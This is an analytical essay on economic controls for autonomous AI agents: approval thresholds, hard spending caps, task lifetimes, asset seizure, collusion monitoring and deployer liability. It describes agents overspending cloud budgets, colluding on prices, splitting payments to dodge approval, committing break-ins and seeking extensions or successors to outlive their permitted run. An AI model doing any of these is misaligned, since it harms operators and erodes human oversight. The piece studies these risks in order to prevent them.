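When funds are sponsor-held, the operator keeps the money and the agent asks before it spends any. The agent cannot buy a tool, rent a second server or lend to another agent on its own. Most agents already work this way, but approval becomes expensive when an agent makes many small purchases. If a person earning $30 an hour takes thirty seconds over each request, every approval costs 25 cents. An agent that makes 200 two-cent purchases a day would spend $4 and use $50 of the person's time. Operators can require approval only for larger payments, though an agent could split a large payment into small ones.

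An agent whose operator holds its funds still faces the threat of insolvency unless the operator also promises to pay its bills. Without that promise, the agent still has reason to bring in money and to influence the person who controls that money.

**Hard spending caps.** Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services should have a hard cap by default, which stops them at a set amount. A soft cap only sends a warning, and he argues that a warning sent at midnight has no effect until somebody wakes up.

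An incident in May 2026 supports him. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent with no spending limit rented five large Amazon servers for a job that a $5-to-$10-a-month server could have handled. It ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. At a steady $272 an hour, a promptly enforced $50 cap would have stopped the agent after about eleven minutes.

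Spending caps are becoming easier to set. Willison notes that Google Cloud introduced them in July 2026 and Amazon Web Services in September, at first for a limited number of customers. Once a project reaches its limit, Amazon pauses it for the rest of the month. The main drawback of a hard cap is that it can stop a useful service halfway through a job, but Willison expects most businesses to prefer that to a surprise bill of $10,000.

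Spending caps have mixed effects on the four behaviours. A cap of $50 prevents the translator from buying its $60 tool. But a cap also makes the agent choosier about jobs. If the translator may use only $10 of tokens a day, enough for five summaries instead of ten, and ten clients offer profitable jobs, it should turn down the five that pay least. A cap set by one provider also does not restrain an agent that has money elsewhere.

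An agent whose task ends soon has less time to recover an investment. With less than six days left, for example, the translator should not buy its tool. An end date should also weaken price agreements, but the agents in Vending-Bench Arena agreed on prices even though their simulated year had a fixed end. A distant end date is therefore not enough to prevent such agreements.

It matters whether the agent's task ends or only its permission to run. An agent whose goal is to translate every archive in the country still has that goal when its thirty days of permitted running time are up, so it has a reason to seek an extension or leave instructions for another agent, whereas one whose only goal is to finish translating a single deed by Friday has no such reason. But with short tasks, somebody has to divide up long projects, check each part and pass on what the last agent learned.

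The operator can pay an agent's running costs whether or not the agent earns anything, and judge its work separately. A translation agent would then no longer have to refuse a useful but badly paid job to protect its reserves, or accept a low price because a bill was due. It might still bargain and invest, since money would help it translate more pages.

Zhang and Shang's six-agent worlds provide some evidence on this question. When the threat of insolvency was removed, the agents almost entirely stopped supporting each other but still competed for work. An agent whose goal is profit would probably also keep bargaining hard, even if someone else paid its operating costs.

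The operator pays for a guaranteed budget, and OpenLife's allowance of $15 a day comes to about $5,500 a year for each agent. An agent that doesn't pay for its own tokens also has less reason to use them carefully, so a guaranteed budget works better with a hard cap. Guaranteed budgets also make price agreements easier for patient sellers to keep, as in the worked example.

### What governments can do

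**Seizable assets.** Qu and colleagues suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. They also consider giving agents a limited form of legal personality, similar to a company's. Someone could then sue an agent, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond (a deposit it forfeits if it causes harm). They give no examples of these measures working on an agent.

The threat of seizure deters an agent only if it has enough to lose. If there is a 5% chance that a court will discover the dishonest job that pays $50 and seize the agent's entire balance, an agent with $2,000 stands to lose $100 on average and should refuse, while one with $100 stands to lose only $5. The poorer agent also has the stronger reason to accept. A $2,000 bond would fix this, but an agent that starts with $100 cannot afford one, so a sponsor would have to pay it.

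The threat of seizure also gives an agent reason to keep a small balance, spend quickly or leave money with a partner. It makes saving for a large investment riskier and allies more useful. Courts could have trouble seizing the money, since Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. This is less of a barrier with the main dollar stablecoins, because their issuers can freeze the coins in a particular wallet, though honest owners then have to trust the issuers not to freeze theirs by mistake.

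Fines for price fixing have a similar limit. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring groups of agents as they work, because agents that behave well alone may collude when they meet, and tests of single agents would miss this. Sanctions and rewards would then make honest conduct the most profitable choice. The proposal is theoretical. In the worked example, two sellers who agree on a price of $8 each gain $30 a day. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching them each day, the fine has to exceed $300 to deter them, which is three times the translator's starting reserves. Better monitoring would allow a smaller fine, but somebody would have to pay for it and agents' messages would become less private.

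**Liability for deployers.** The law does not treat software as a legal person, so responsibility usually falls on whoever developed, deployed or operated it. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide. In *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down*, Tangermann (2026) asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic are liable for the break-ins their AI agents have committed. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of live agents in February 2026, concludes that responsibility for the harm such agents cause remains unresolved.

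Making the deployer pay gives the deployer a reason to add caps, choose shorter tasks or keep control of the money, but it does not change what the agent gains from refusing, bargaining, investing or forming alliances. It is useful against a company with assets and a reputation, but much less so against an anonymous user who loads $20 into an Automaton and abandons it. Qu and colleagues also warn that if agents had legal personality, a deployer might blame the agent and leave victims to claim against an empty wallet. They would therefore keep people who enable or profit from an agent liable alongside it.

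The drawback is that some useful agents would never run, especially those of small operators who cannot afford a lawsuit. Compulsory insurance would spread the risk, but making the agent pay the premium would bring it closer to insolvency. If the translator had to pay $2 a day for cover, its fixed cost would rise from $10 to $12.
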